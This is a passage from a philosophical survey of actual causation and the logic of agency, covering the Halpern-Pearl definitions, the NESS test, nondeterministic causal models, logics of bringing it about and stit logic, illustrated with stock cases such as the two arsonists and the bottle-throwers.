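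*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* uses the standard richer model. It has two more variables, SH for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and BH for Billy's rock hitting it, with these equations:

SH = ST
BH = BT × (1 − SH)
BS = max(SH, BH)

| Intervention | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what actually happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| do(ST = 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
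| do(ST = 0, BH = 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(BT = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, because Billy's rock would have hit instead. But his rock did not actually hit, so we may hold BH at 0. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, which makes her throw a cause. Billy's throw is not even part of a cause, because holding variables at their actual values cannot stop Suzy's rock. The imagined situation is strange, since Billy throws accurately at a bottle with nothing in the way and his rock does not hit it. Halpern and Pearl need this situation only to isolate the effect of Suzy's rock, and they don't claim that it would have happened.

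Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, whether an event counts as a cause can depend on which variables the model includes. Critics might object that such a definition cannot settle any dispute. In their 2005 paper, Halpern and Pearl argued that this dependence is an advantage because it rightly shifts the dispute to which model better represents the situation. Two people who disagree about whether Billy's throw was a cause can look for a relevant fact that one of them has left out. Here they would find one, since the three-variable model cannot distinguish a rock that hits from a rock that arrives too late.

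This defence is less convincing when the added variable should make no difference. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes this problem in his own earlier definition. Suppose that Billy throws, Suzy does not and the bottle shatters. The definition correctly implied that Suzy's failure to throw was not a cause. But if the modeller added a variable for whether her aim was good, so that her rock would hit only if she threw accurately, the definition implied that her failure to throw was a cause, even though the variable added no new information about the bottle.

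Halpern writes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causality is the right one, and that the most we can do is show that it is useful.

### The NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed an idea of Hart and Honoré's into an alternative to the but-for test, called the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, and the set would not be sufficient without it. The event is still a cause if some other set was also sufficient.

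Ann's match belongs to a set that was sufficient for the fire and does not include Bob's match. Without her match that set would not have been sufficient, so her match was a cause. Bob's match was a cause for the same reason. This is the clearest difference from Halpern's 2015 definition, under which each match is only part of a cause. In the shooting, Alice's firing and Beth's standing still were sufficient together, but neither was sufficient alone, so both were causes. In the backup thrower case, Suzy's throw counts as a cause because it was enough to break the bottle.

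Halpern removes the candidate cause and checks whether the outcome can disappear, whereas Wright checks whether the conditions actually present were enough for the outcome. Wright's approach handles overdetermination easily, but "sufficient" still needs explaining. When both children throw, Billy's throw also seems sufficient, since an accurate throw guarantees that the bottle will shatter one way or another. His throw would then count as a cause. The usual reply is that a sufficient set must contain every step by which a throw breaks a bottle, including the rock's striking the bottle while it is intact, which Billy's rock never did. This reply gives the right verdict, but, like a structural model, it relies on knowing how causes of this kind work.

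In his 2008 paper Halpern used structural equations to give a definition of causation based on the NESS test. He proved that by this definition a cause is always a single event. He also found conditions under which it agrees with the version of the Halpern-Pearl definition then current, which counted each arsonist's match as a cause by itself. All of Halpern and Pearl's own examples meet those conditions. The NESS test does not help with omissions, however, because the Queen's failure to water my flowers was as necessary to the set of conditions that killed them as the gardener's was.

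### Equations that leave several values open

In a standard structural model, the values on the right of an equation determine exactly one value for the variable on the left. In Beckers's nondeterministic models, an equation instead gives a set of values, any of which the variable might take. If a treatment only sometimes cures a patient, the equation for recovery can give the set {0, 1}.

To evaluate a counterfactual in a nondeterministic causal model, Beckers keeps a variable's actual value if the supposed change leaves the inputs to its equation alone. If the change alters those inputs, the variable can take any value the equation allows. In his example, a patient receives the usual one of two treatments and does not recover. Had doctors given her the other treatment, she might have recovered. But if they do give her the other treatment and she does not recover, then it is a fact that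 she does not recover with it. The order of observing and intervening therefore matters, whereas in a deterministic model with a known context, observing the patient and then imagining an intervention gives the same answer as intervening and then observing her.

Beckers counts an outcome as dependent on an act if the outcome might have been different had the act been different. He then defines an act as an actual cause if the outcome depends on it in some structural simplification of the model. We simplify a model by deleting an arrow between two variables, provided that no other path leads from the first to the second. The equation for the second variable then allows every value it could have given under any value of the first. In the late preemption case, we delete the arrow from BH to BS. The bottle still shatters if Suzy's rock hits, but if it does not, BS can be 0 or 1. So if Suzy had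 not thrown, the bottle might have survived, and her throw is a cause. The only other simplifications leave no path from Billy's throw to the bottle shattering, so his throw is not a cause.

Beckers justifies this by appealing to the purpose of causal claims. Someone learning a causal model may choose the simplest one that fits the data but still suspect that it is wrong. If she learns that one thing was an actual cause of another, she can rule out every model in which no path connects them. Beckers complains that few earlier writers explained why anyone should care what would have happened without a backup cause.

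With this change, if we delete the arrow from Bob's match to the house, the house might have stood without Ann's match, so each match is again a cause by itself. In the backup thrower case, deleting the arrow from BT to BS makes Suzy's throw a cause. The change also lets us say that the bomb with the Geiger counter might not have exploded if nobody had turned the dial. But a list of possible values doesn't include their probabilities. If somebody turned the dial to make an explosion less likely and the bomb exploded anyway, turning the dial would still count as a cause, because the bomb might not have exploded otherwise. Beckers leaves a version with probabilities to future work.

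Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, object that it is unclear how his models would represent the order of events in time. They use the situation calculus, a logic in which every change results from a named action in a sequence. The agent chooses an action, and the environment determines its outcome. An action certainly causes an effect if it is a cause in every way the sequence could have turned out, and possibly causes it if it is a cause in at least one. Suppose a robot crosses two dangerous places and may become vulnerable at either. Entering the first place possibly, but not certainly, causes it to become vulnerable. The number of cases to check grows exponentially with the number of uncertain actions, so Khan and colleagues also show how to reason backwards from the effect to the starting situation without listing every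 case.

### Causes without interventions

*A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that Halpern's 2015 definition can be stated using Lewis's closest worlds instead of interventions. In its semantics, a possible state consists of a set of facts and a set of causal rules. One state is at least as close to the actual state as another if it keeps all the actual rules and facts that the other keeps. A minimal change to the rules plays the role of Lewis's small miracle.

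Write A ◇→ C for "if A were the case, C might be", and let U state the actual values of all the exogenous variables. For a single event c, their theorem implies that c is an actual cause of φ exactly when these three formulas are true:

c
(¬c ∧ U) ◇→ ¬φ
U □→ φ

The formulas mean that c happened, that the outcome might not have occurred without c against the same background, and that the outcome would occur against this background. When a cause consists of several events, the last formula expands into a condition that serves the same purpose as AC3.

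These formulas do not require Billy's action to be held fixed, and there is more than one closest state in which Suzy does not throw. In one, Billy follows his rule and throws, and the bottle shatters. In another, he breaks his rule and does not throw, and the bottle survives. Neither state is closer, because the first preserves Billy's rule while the second preserves the fact that he did not throw. Both therefore count, so the bottle might have survived if Suzy had not thrown.

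The result removes one reason to think that Lewis's approach and the structural one compete. It holds for acyclic models whose variables are all true or false. It also departs from both of Lewis's formal conditions, since some states cannot be compared for closeness and a state need not be closer to itself than every other state is. A ranking that met his first condition would have to place one of Billy's two responses closer than the other or place them equally close. Since the causal rules are part of each state, the theory presupposes causal information, just as the equations do.

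### Finding every cause

Applying AC2 by hand is easy with three variables, but the number of combinations to try grows quickly. Earlier exact methods returned a single smallest cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* keeps the 2015 definition and presents an algorithm proven to find every actual cause and nothing else. Measures that share out responsibility need this complete list of causes.

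The algorithm works backwards from the absence of the outcome. For the arsonists, it first finds the assignments in which the house does not burn. The equations allow only one, in which neither match is dropped. It then takes sets of variables that could have affected the house, tries every way of dividing each set into a candidate cause and a group held at its actual values, and checks whether any of those assignments fits. Changing Ann's match alone does not prevent the fire, because Bob's is still burning, but changing both does. The algorithm discards any larger set that contains a cause it has already found.

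In tests on randomly generated models of true-or-false variables, the algorithm was typically more than ten times as fast as a brute-force search. It still needs up to 3ⁿ checks for an outcome with n upstream variables. On a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, all the tests with up to 15 variables finished, but attempts with 16 ran out of memory. The shooting, fire and bottle examples are small enough for the algorithm to handle, but someone must first write down the correct equations.

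## Logics of bringing it about

Logics of bringing it about treat "agent i brings it about that" as an operator, written Eᵢ, which turns one proposition into another, as "necessarily" does. They do this without the equations of a causal model, which needs one connecting Dan's death to Alice's shot and to what Beth did in order to determine whether Alice caused the death. EASSS's *Logics of agency* (2018), a set of lecture slides, uses the example of a king who is responsible for Anselm's exile. If i is the king and φ is "Anselm is in exile", then Eᵢφ is "the king brings it about that Anselm is in exile". Because Eᵢφ is also a proposition, we can apply the operator again. ¬Eᵢφ means only that i does not bring φ about, whereas Eᵢ¬Eᵢφ is one way to express that i refrains from doing so.

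### From Anselm to Elgesem

Anselm, who became Archbishop of Canterbury in 1093, seems to have been the first to analyse doing in this way. *Anselm's logic of agency* (Uckelman 2009) examines his notes on the Latin verb *facere*, "to do", which his friend Eadmer compiled after his death. Anselm held that whoever does something either makes something so or makes something not so. He also listed six things a speaker might mean by saying that someone caused a man to be dead. The person may have killed him directly, not prevented his death, armed the killer, not armed the victim, disarmed the victim, or not disarmed the killer. Anselm thought only the first use was proper, but he also wanted to explain the others, partly because scripture uses "do" so loosely. Beth's standing still is closest to the last, not disarming the killer.

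Herzig and colleagues trace the modern logic of bringing about to Stig Kanger and Ingmar Pörn. Brian Chellas proposed a related operator in 1969 in a study of imperatives, and Dag Elgesem gave the logic a new semantics in 1993.

### Means, time and intention

Eᵢφ does not specify an act, so the logic gives the same description of a woman who poisons her husband and a woman who shoots hers. This lets logicians avoid the question of what an action is, but it is a drawback when the means matter. A museum might let its staff tilt a display table but forbid them to jolt it. If either act puts a vase on the floor, Eᵢφ cannot express the difference. Governatori and Rotolo (2005), in *On the Axiomatisation of Elgesem's Logic of Agency and Ability*, accept that we sometimes need to mention the means. They also think that leaving the means out makes it easy to combine agency with obligations, powers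 and beliefs in one logic.

The operator also doesn't represent how long the agent took, so building a cathedral and flicking a switch have the same form. It doesn't imply intention either. According to Governatori and Rotolo, most logics give "sees to it that" the same properties as "brings it about that", although "sees to it that" suggests a deliberate act. Sergot (2008), in *The logic of unwitting collective agency*, studies agency that is unintended. His agents may be people, robots or simple devices, and they need not know that the other agents exist.

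### The principles

Elgesem's logic has four basic principles for bringing about, where ⊤ stands for any logical truth:

1. Eᵢφ → φ
2. If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, so are Eᵢφ and Eᵢψ.
3. ¬Eᵢ⊤
4. (Eᵢφ ∧ Eᵢψ) → Eᵢ(φ ∧ ψ)

The first is the principle of success, that whatever an agent brings about is true. Someone who flicks the switch of a lamp with a dead bulb has tried to light the room but has not brought it about that the room is lit.

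By the second principle, it does not matter how we word the result. A caretaker who brings it about that the two doors are not both open also brings it about that at least one is closed. In an example from Herzig and colleagues, Zorro is Don Diego. If we count "Zorro is dead" and "Don Diego is dead" as the same proposition, then a sergeant who brings about the first also brings about the second. Intention does not work like this, since the sergeant may want Zorro dead and wish Don Diego no harm.

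The third principle is that nobody brings about a logical truth. In Anthony Kenny's example, the President of the United States has the power to bring it about that Moscow is destroyed, but not that Moscow either is or is not destroyed. Not everyone accepts this principle. Chellas's 1969 operator required only that the agent's choice at the previous moment guarantee φ now. Any choice guarantees a logical truth, so on his account everybody brings about every logical truth.

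The fourth principle lets us combine results. If a cook brings it about that the rice is done, and also brings it about that the sauce is hot, then she brings it about that the rice is done and the sauce is hot. Governatori and Rotolo point out that this assumes she does both at the same time.

The converse fails, because someone can bring about a conjunction without bringing about each part. A woman who turns on a lamp at night brings it about that the lamp is on and it is night, but she does not bring it about that it is night. Adding the converse to the other principles would also imply that nobody can bring about anything. Suppose Ann brings it about that the house burns. "The house burns" is logically equivalent to "the house burns and ⊤", so by the second principle she brings about the latter. By the converse, she would then bring about ⊤, which the third principle rules out.

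Logicians disagree about whether someone can bring it about that A or B without bringing about either one. Someone who tosses a coin, for example, seems to bring it about that it lands heads or tails without bringing it about that it lands heads or that it lands tails. Uckelman thinks that a logic faithful to Anselm should not allow this. She therefore finds the "sees to it" logics of recent decades a poor model of his theory, although papers on these logics often cite him.

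### Pörn's two conditions

These principles constrain the operator but do not explain when an agent brings something about. Pörn built his explanation from two simpler operators, which the EASSS slides set out. Dᵢφ is true if φ holds in every hypothetical situation in which i does at least as much as she actually does. D′ᵢφ is true if φ fails in every hypothetical situation in which the opposite of everything she does is the case. He then defined:

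Eᵢφ = Dᵢφ ∧ ¬D′ᵢ¬φ

The first half is a positive condition, that φ is necessary given what i does. The second half is a negative condition, that D′ᵢ¬φ is false. D′ᵢ¬φ means that ¬φ fails, and so φ holds, in every situation in which i does the opposite, so φ would have happened anyway. By denying this, Pörn requires only that φ *might* not have happened but for what i did. Using D′ᵢφ instead would require that φ *would* not have happened, which is much closer to the but-for test. Either way, the operator contains a counterfactual, although Eᵢφ looks like a plain report of what someone did.

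Critics doubted that Pörn's situations made sense. Terence Horgan complained in 1979 that Pörn never explained what it is to do "the opposite" of everything one does. For example, it is hard to say what the opposite of standing still would be.

Sergot avoids the problem by starting from a list of the ways in which a situation could develop. On his definition, i brings φ about if φ holds in every development in which i acts as she actually does, and fails in at least one other development of the same situation. He doesn't need to add that i acts differently in that other development, because the first condition already ensures it. He also defines a stricter operator for bringing φ about alone, which requires that φ fail in some development in which i acts differently and everyone else acts as they actually do.

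We can apply both definitions to the three running cases, using all four combinations of acts in each.

| Agent's actual act | Does the act guarantee the outcome? | Might the outcome have failed? | Might it have failed with the other agent's act unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice fires | No | Yes | Yes |
| Beth stands still | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ann drops a match | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bob drops a match | Yes | Yes | No |
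| Suzy throws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Billy holds back | No | Yes | No |

Ann and Bob each bring it about that the house burns, but neither does so alone. In a similar example from Sergot, two blind robots push against a spring-loaded door that either could keep shut. If we replaced "might" with "would", neither arsonist would bring about the fire, just as neither passes the but-for test.

Suzy alone brings about the breaking, because the bottle survives without her throw if Billy's actual inaction is held fixed. Halpern and Pearl take the same step when they hold Billy's variable at 0. This assumes that there is a possible development in which neither child throws. If Billy is certain to throw whenever Suzy does not, the bottle breaks in every development and nobody brings the breaking about.

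### When a guarantee is too much to ask

The surprising rows are Alice's and Beth's. Alice shot Dan dead, but she did not bring about his death, because Beth could have hit her arm. Removing Beth from the example would make little difference, since the gun might have jammed.

The same problem arises with ordinary accidents. Suppose a man lifts one end of a table with a vase on it. The vase might stay put or fall without breaking, but this time it falls and breaks. We would say that he broke it. By Pörn's and Sergot's definitions, he brought it about that the table tilted but not that the vase broke. Most of what we say people have done involves some luck of this kind, so requiring an action to guarantee its result excludes much of it.

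If we drop the guarantee and keep only the counterfactual, the condition becomes either too strong or too weak. Requiring that the vase would have survived whatever else the man had done is too strong, because he could have broken the vase by jolting the table. Requiring only that the vase might have survived is too weak. Suppose he carries the vase outdoors and it starts to rain. Had he left the vase indoors, it might not have rained, so by this condition he brought about the rain. A structural model would rule this out because it would have no arrow from carrying the vase to the weather, but the logic has nothing equivalent to an arrow.

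### Elgesem's goals and abilities

Elgesem starts from the idea of goal-directed behaviour, which he takes from Gerd Sommerhoff's work on control. He represents a goal as the set X of worlds in which it is achieved. For each agent, a function f takes the actual world w and a goal X and returns the set f(w, X) of worlds in which the agent exercises the ability she has in w to bring about X. She brings about X in w if w belongs to f(w, X).

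The principles of success, combination and no logical truths each come from a condition on f. For success, every world in f(w, X) must be in X. For combination, any world in both f(w, X) and f(w, Y) must be in f(w, X ∩ Y), where X ∩ Y is the set of worlds where both goals are achieved. For no logical truths, f(w, W) must be empty, where W is the set of all worlds.

Elgesem uses the same function to define a separate operator for ability. An agent can bring about X in w if f(w, X) contains at least one world. So whoever brings something about is able to, but an agent can have an ability without using it. Herzig and colleagues give the example of a lion in a zoo, which can catch a zebra. Beth can likewise bring it about that Dan lives if there is some world in which she exercises that ability by hitting Alice's arm, though she does not do so in the actual world. Being able to bring about "φ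 or ψ" also does not imply being able to bring about either one. For example, I can draw a red or black card from a shuffled pack, but I cannot draw either colour at will.

Governatori and Rotolo found a gap in Elgesem's axioms. In his semantics nobody is able to bring about a contradiction, since a contradiction is true in no world, but the axioms do not imply this. Adding it as another axiom closes the gap. They also considered leaving the axiom out, which would allow someone to have an ability that circumstances always prevent her from using, but they thought such a practical ability would be empty.

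As Governatori and Rotolo explain, Elgesem takes the agent's act to be causally necessary for the goal but not sufficient, because success also depends on the circumstances. Alice can therefore bring about Dan's death without guaranteeing it. But the three conditions on f do not determine whether the actual world belongs in f(w, X) when X is Dan's death. The modeller has to decide that first, using a judgement about Alice that the semantics does not supply.

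### Acting through another person

Lawyers have a maxim, *quid facit per alium facit per se*, that whoever acts through another acts himself. In the logic it becomes:

EᵢEⱼφ → Eᵢφ

The king's case supports it. If he makes his officers drive Anselm out of the country, he has brought about Anselm's exile, even if he never left the palace. But suppose a teacher makes a pupil solve a sum on the board. She has brought it about that he solves the sum, yet we would hesitate to say that she solved it, since she wanted him to do it himself.

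Chellas accepted the principle and Elgesem rejected it. Others went further and held that if i makes j bring φ about, then i does *not* bring it about, because they wanted Eᵢ to cover only what an agent does directly. Herzig and colleagues describe a compromise by Santos and colleagues, who use one operator for direct action and another for indirect action, and apply the maxim only to the second. This seems right for the two examples, since "she solved it" suggests that the teacher worked out the solution herself, while "the king exiled him" does not suggest that the king carried out the exile himself.

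Sergot proves the principle for his weaker operator. If i's act guarantees that j brings φ about, it also guarantees φ, because whatever j brings about is true. j could bring φ about only if φ might have been false, so i meets the second condition too. With his stricter operator the situation never arises, because one agent cannot alone bring it about that another alone brings something about.

### When one person's act limits another's

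Suppose a vase stands in a yard, and Carl has a duty to carry it indoors. Dora carries it to the shed instead, and they cannot both move it at once. Her act guarantees that Carl fails in his duty, so by Sergot's weaker definition she brings about his failure. But Carl's not carrying the vase indoors also guarantees the failure, so he brings it about too. Dora also brings it about that Carl brings about his failure. Saying that Carl brings about his failure sounds like an accusation, although he could do nothing once Dora had acted.

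Sergot offers three readings of the excuse "the others made me do it". The weakest is that I brought φ about, but the others' acts would have guaranteed φ too. A stronger reading is that the others' acts together guaranteed that I would bring φ about. The strongest, which Carl can also claim, is that one particular person brought it about that I brought φ about.

The verdicts also depend on how finely we describe the case. Imagine two cyclists riding towards each other, who will crash unless both swerve left or both swerve right. If each may go either way, neither alone can bring about a crash. If the second always swerves left by reflex, we could treat her swerve as fixed, and then the first cyclist alone brings about any crash. Or we could still count her swerving right as a possibility, though her reflex excludes it, and then neither cyclist alone brings about a crash. Suppose instead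 that the second cyclist copies the first, who swerves left. If we treat both swerves as a single step, the first cyclist brings it about that the second brings about her own swerve. If we treat them as two steps, the second swerve is already unavoidable when it happens, so the second cyclist does not bring it about.

Herzig and colleagues discuss two people at a door too narrow for both. If we list only completed movements and one person goes through, both people bring it about that the second stays behind. If we list attempts instead, and the second person also tried to go through, only the first brings this about. Listing attempts also removes the conflict between their options, because both people can try to go through even though they cannot both succeed.

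## Stit logic: seeing to it that something happens

Sergot's definitions compare the ways one situation could develop. Stit logic ("stit" is short for "sees to it that") joins many such situations into a tree, so it can also represent a sequence of choices. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed the theory in a series of papers beginning in 1988. In every version, an agent sees to an outcome only if her choice guarantees it.

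Many philosophers follow Donald Davidson in treating actions as events. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, objects that events, unlike sentences, have no negations. Treating buttering as a kind of event therefore does little to explain "Jones refrained from buttering the toast". Orders, promises and obligations raise the same problem, because we order or promise that somebody do something. A stit sentence, like Eᵢφ, can be embedded in a sentence about refraining, ordering, promising or being obliged.

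### A tree of moments

We start with a set of moments and the relation "earlier than". A moment can have several possible futures but only one past, so if two different moments both come before a third, one of them comes before the other. The moments therefore form a tree. A history is a complete path through the tree, from the earliest moments onwards with nothing left out. Several histories can pass through a single moment m, and these are the courses of events still open at m.

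Suppose Ann is holding a lit match at noon. Whether "the house will burn" is true at noon depends on which history we follow from there. Stit logicians therefore evaluate a sentence at a moment m paired with a history h, written m/h. The sentence □φ, read "φ is settled", is true at m/h if φ is true at m on every history that passes through m. At noon it is settled that Ann is holding a lit match, but not that the house will burn.

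### Choices as sets of histories

A choice rules out some histories and leaves others open. If Ann drops her match, she rules out every history on which she holds on to it, but she leaves open whether it rains the next day. Stit logic represents a choice as the set of histories it leaves open. The choices available to an agent at m form a partition of the histories through m, meaning that each of these histories belongs to exactly one choice. The choice that contains h is what the agent does at m/h.

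A choice in this sense is a particular act at a particular moment and not, as Canavotto stresses, a repeatable type of act such as dropping a match. An agent may have only one choice at a moment, which then contains every history. Belnap suspects that most of us are in this position most of the time, and he is sure that we are when asleep.

The partitions must meet two conditions. The first, *no choice between undivided histories*, says that if two histories both pass through some moment later than m, no choice at m can separate them. Suppose Ann sets out for the forest at noon and at one o'clock either drops a match or does not. The histories on which she drops it and those on which she does not are still undivided just before one, so nothing she does at noon can separate them. She may already intend to drop the match, but stit logic does not represent intentions.

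*Independence of agents* is a condition on choices that different agents make at the same moment. Any combination of available choices, one for each agent, must have at least one history in common. Belnap calls this condition "something happens", because the world must be able to continue whatever each agent chooses. Sergot's case of Dora and Carl, who cannot both move the vase, violates it.

### Chellas stit and deliberative stit

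Chellas stit, or cstit, has the simplest definition. Write [i]φ for "i sees to it that φ" in this sense:

[i]φ is true at m/h if and only if φ is true at m on every history in the choice that i makes at m/h.

Chellas stit is named after Brian Chellas, although Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, point out that his 1969 operator did not assume independence. Chellas stit requires only that an agent's choice guarantee the outcome, so every agent sees to everything that is already settled. Under this definition, Ann sees to it that two and two make four when she drops her match.

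Deliberative stit, or dstit, removes these cases by adding a negative condition:

[i dstit]φ is true at m/h if and only if [i]φ is true at m/h and φ is false at m on at least one history through m.

In symbols, [i dstit]φ is equivalent to [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ. We can also define Chellas stit from deliberative stit, because [i]φ is equivalent to [i dstit]φ ∨ □φ. Franz von Kutschera proposed the deliberative operator in 1986, and John Horty proposed it independently in 1989. The name comes from Aristotle's remark that we deliberate only about what is in the future and could be otherwise.

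If an agent sees to φ in Chellas's sense, she also sees to everything that φ implies. This does not hold for deliberative stit. A woman who turns on a lamp at night deliberatively sees to it that the lamp is on and it is night, but she does not deliberatively see to it that it is night.

Deliberative stit satisfies all four of Elgesem's principles for bringing about. It also has the same form as the weaker of Sergot's two definitions, but uses histories through a moment where Sergot uses developments of a situation. Stit logic adds the tree and the independence of agents.

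### Looking back to an earlier choice

Chellas stit and deliberative stit describe an agent at the moment of choosing, so the sentence after "sees to it that" is usually about the future. Belnap and Perloff's original operator, achievement stit, describes the result after the fact, as when we say that Ann has seen to it that the house is now in ruins. It requires a way to compare histories at the same clock time, so Belnap assumes we can group the moments of the tree into instants, each containing one moment from every history.

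An agent has seen to φ at a moment m if she made a choice at an earlier moment w that meets two conditions. The positive condition is that φ is true at m and at every other moment of the same instant that her choice left open. The negative condition is that at some moment of that instant, on a history through w, φ is not settled.

This definition has trouble with actions that need continued effort. Suppose a woman runs a mile in exactly ten minutes. She could have dropped out at any point, so no single earlier choice guaranteed that she would finish in that time. Belnap therefore allows a chain of choices, continuing up to the finish, to replace the single choice at w.

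### The axioms

If we leave out tenses, a short list of axioms is enough for Chellas stit. Ming Xu's system for agents 1 to n has:

1. the axioms of the modal logic S5 for □
2. the axioms of S5 for each [i]
3. □φ → [i]φ
4. (◇[1]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇[n]φₙ) → ◇([1]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ [n]φₙ)

The S5 axioms for □ state that whatever follows from settled things is settled, that whatever is settled is true, and that if something is possible, it is settled that it is possible. For an agent, they imply that whatever she sees to is true, and that if she does not see to φ, she sees to it that she does not see to φ. The third axiom holds because each choice contains only histories that pass through the moment, so anything true on all histories through the moment is true on every history in the choice.

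The fourth axiom expresses independence. If each agent could see to something, then all of them could do so at once. Xu proved that these axioms, together with two standard rules of inference, yield exactly the formulas that are true in all stit models.

### The shooting, the fire and the bottle

To model the shooting, suppose that Alice and Beth choose at the same moment. Four histories pass through that moment. Alice's choices are the rows of the table and Beth's are the columns.

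| | Beth stands still | Beth hits Alice's arm |
|---|---|---|
| Alice fires | h₁: Dan dies (actual) | h₂: Dan lives |
| Alice does not fire | h₃: Dan lives | h₄: Dan lives |

Alice's choice to fire contains h₁ and h₂. Dan lives on h₂, so she does not see to it that he dies, in either Chellas's sense or the deliberative one. Beth could have prevented his death. Alice only sees to it that Dan will die unless Beth hits her arm. Beth does not see to it that Dan dies either, because her choice contains h₃.

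Stit logic also covers groups, whose choices are the overlaps of their members' choices. Alice's and Beth's choices have only h₁ in common, so together they see to it that Dan dies. This describes the murderer and the frightened bystander as equal partners. The model cannot distinguish them, because swapping the two women would leave the pattern of deaths and survivals unchanged.

If Beth was too frightened to move, we might give her only one choice, which removes h₂ and h₄ from the model. Alice's firing then guarantees Dan's death, so she does see to it. Whether Alice saw to the death therefore depends on whether Beth could move, and it is hard to believe that a jury should have to ask that before deciding what Alice did.

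The arsonist case raises no such difficulty. The house burns on both histories on which Ann drops her match, whether or not Bob drops his, and it survives on the history on which neither drops one. Ann therefore deliberatively sees to it that the house burns, and so does Bob. In stit logic, each is individually the agent of the fire, although neither passes the but-for test.

The result for Suzy depends on what kind of backup Billy is. If he throws automatically whenever she does not, we cannot give him two choices at the moment when she chooses, because independence would then require a history on which neither child throws. He must have a single choice, which makes him more like part of the surroundings than someone who chooses. The bottle breaks on both remaining histories, so the breaking is settled. Everyone in the model, including Suzy and Billy, therefore trivially sees to it in Chellas's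 sense, but nobody deliberatively sees to it.

Suppose instead that Billy chooses at a later moment, after seeing what Suzy does. If he could hold back at that moment, the tree contains a history on which the bottle survives, and Suzy, by throwing, deliberatively sees to it that the bottle breaks. Billy's determination to throw makes no difference, because the tree shows which histories are possible, not how likely they are.

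With achievement stit, the answer can even change over time. Suppose the backup is automatic but Billy's rock would arrive two seconds after Suzy's. One second after her rock hits, the bottle is in pieces, while on the other history it is still whole. Both conditions hold, so Suzy has seen to it that the bottle is in pieces. A few seconds later, the bottle is in pieces on both histories, so the negative condition fails and she no longer counts as having seen to it.

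### Refraining

For Belnap, as in the logics of bringing about, to refrain from seeing to it that φ is to see to it that one does not see to it that φ.

Chellas stit cannot distinguish refraining from merely not seeing to φ. Its S5 axioms imply that anyone who does not see to φ also sees to it that she does not. With deliberative stit, refraining is [i dstit]¬[i dstit]φ, which simplifies to:

¬[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]φ

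An agent refrains from seeing to it that φ when she does not guarantee φ but had a choice that would have guaranteed it. Beth refrained from seeing to it that Dan lives, because hitting Alice's arm would have saved him whatever Alice did. Alice also refrained, because she could have saved him by not firing. If fear left Beth no choice, she merely failed to see to it that Dan lives.

Now suppose that an agent refrains from refraining from seeing to φ. She is then not refraining, but she could have been, which requires that φ is not settled and that at least one of her choices would guarantee it. She must have made such a choice, because otherwise she would be refraining. She therefore deliberatively sees to φ. The same reasoning works in reverse, so refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing.

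For achievement stit, Belnap found that refraining from refraining implies doing only if there are no "busy choosers". A busy chooser is an agent who makes infinitely many real choices within a limited period, as the runner does if she can drop out at every point of the mile. Belnap drew a counterexample with a busy chooser but admitted that he did not understand it intuitively. The implication holds for ordinary agents, and he used it to dismiss stories in which someone supposedly refrains from refraining by getting drunk or having a friend tie him up. Busy choosers are impossible if time comes in separate steps, because only finitely many steps fit between two moments.

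### Making someone else act

Independence has a surprising consequence. For any two different agents i and j:

[i][j]φ ↔ □φ

An agent i can see to it that another agent j sees to φ only if φ is already settled. To prove this, suppose that [i][j]φ is true at m/h, and take any other history h′ through m. By independence, some history h″ belongs both to the choice i makes on h and to the choice j makes on h′. Since i's choice guarantees that j sees to φ, j sees to φ on h″. But j makes the same choice on h′ as on h″, so φ is also true on h′. Since h′ could be any history through m, φ is settled. The result is stronger for deliberative stit, where no agent can deliberatively see to it that another agent deliberatively sees to anything.

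This rules out the king who makes his officers exile Anselm, even if he gives his order at noon and they act at one o'clock. If the officers deliberatively see to the exile at one, then some history through that moment does not contain the exile. At noon the king could not separate the histories that pass through that later moment, so his order left open the one without the exile and did not guarantee that the officers would see to the exile at one. He could have guaranteed the exile itself by leaving them no alternative, but then they would not have seen to it.

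Canavotto concludes that independence is a strong assumption, because it rules out one agent making another do something or preventing her from doing it. Such cases are common in ordinary life, and include threats, orders and people physically getting in each other's way. For two agents, Balbiani and colleagues show that the equivalence between [i][j]φ and □φ can replace the independence axiom, so anyone who accepts independence for two agents must also accept this equivalence.

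Defenders of independence can reply that it applies only to simultaneous choices. If Dora has already moved the vase when Carl arrives, the tree can show that he no longer has the option of carrying it indoors. If both reach for it at once, we can describe their choices as attempts. Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2013), in *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms*, mention such a reading, on which an agent's choices are the actions she can try. They treat a stit model as a game form, a game without the players' preferences. Independence is unsurprising in a game, since a player cannot remove an opponent's simultaneous moves.

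But an attempt guarantees less than a completed action. If Dora and Carl both try to move the vase, it may not move at all. Dora's attempt therefore does not guarantee that the vase ends up in the shed, so she does not see to it that the vase ends up there, even in a history where Carl never tries and she carries it there without trouble. Describing choices as attempts preserves independence by making Dora's case like Alice's. Canavotto instead adds causal notions to stit logic.

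### The open future

Stit logic also seems to require that determinism be false. If the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future, exactly one history passes through each moment. Each agent then has only one choice, and whatever is true is settled, so [i]φ is equivalent to φ and nobody deliberatively sees to anything.

A court that relied on deliberative stit would therefore have to acquit Ann and Bob if physicists established determinism. This seems wrong, since we don't need to know any fundamental physics to tell that the arsonists burned the house down. Compatibilists, who think that people can act freely even if determinism is true, would object to a definition that rules this out.

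Belnap accepts that a world with only one possible future contains no agency. He presents the branching tree as a description of how the world objectively is, which explains why his theory has this consequence but gives a compatibilist no reason to accept it.

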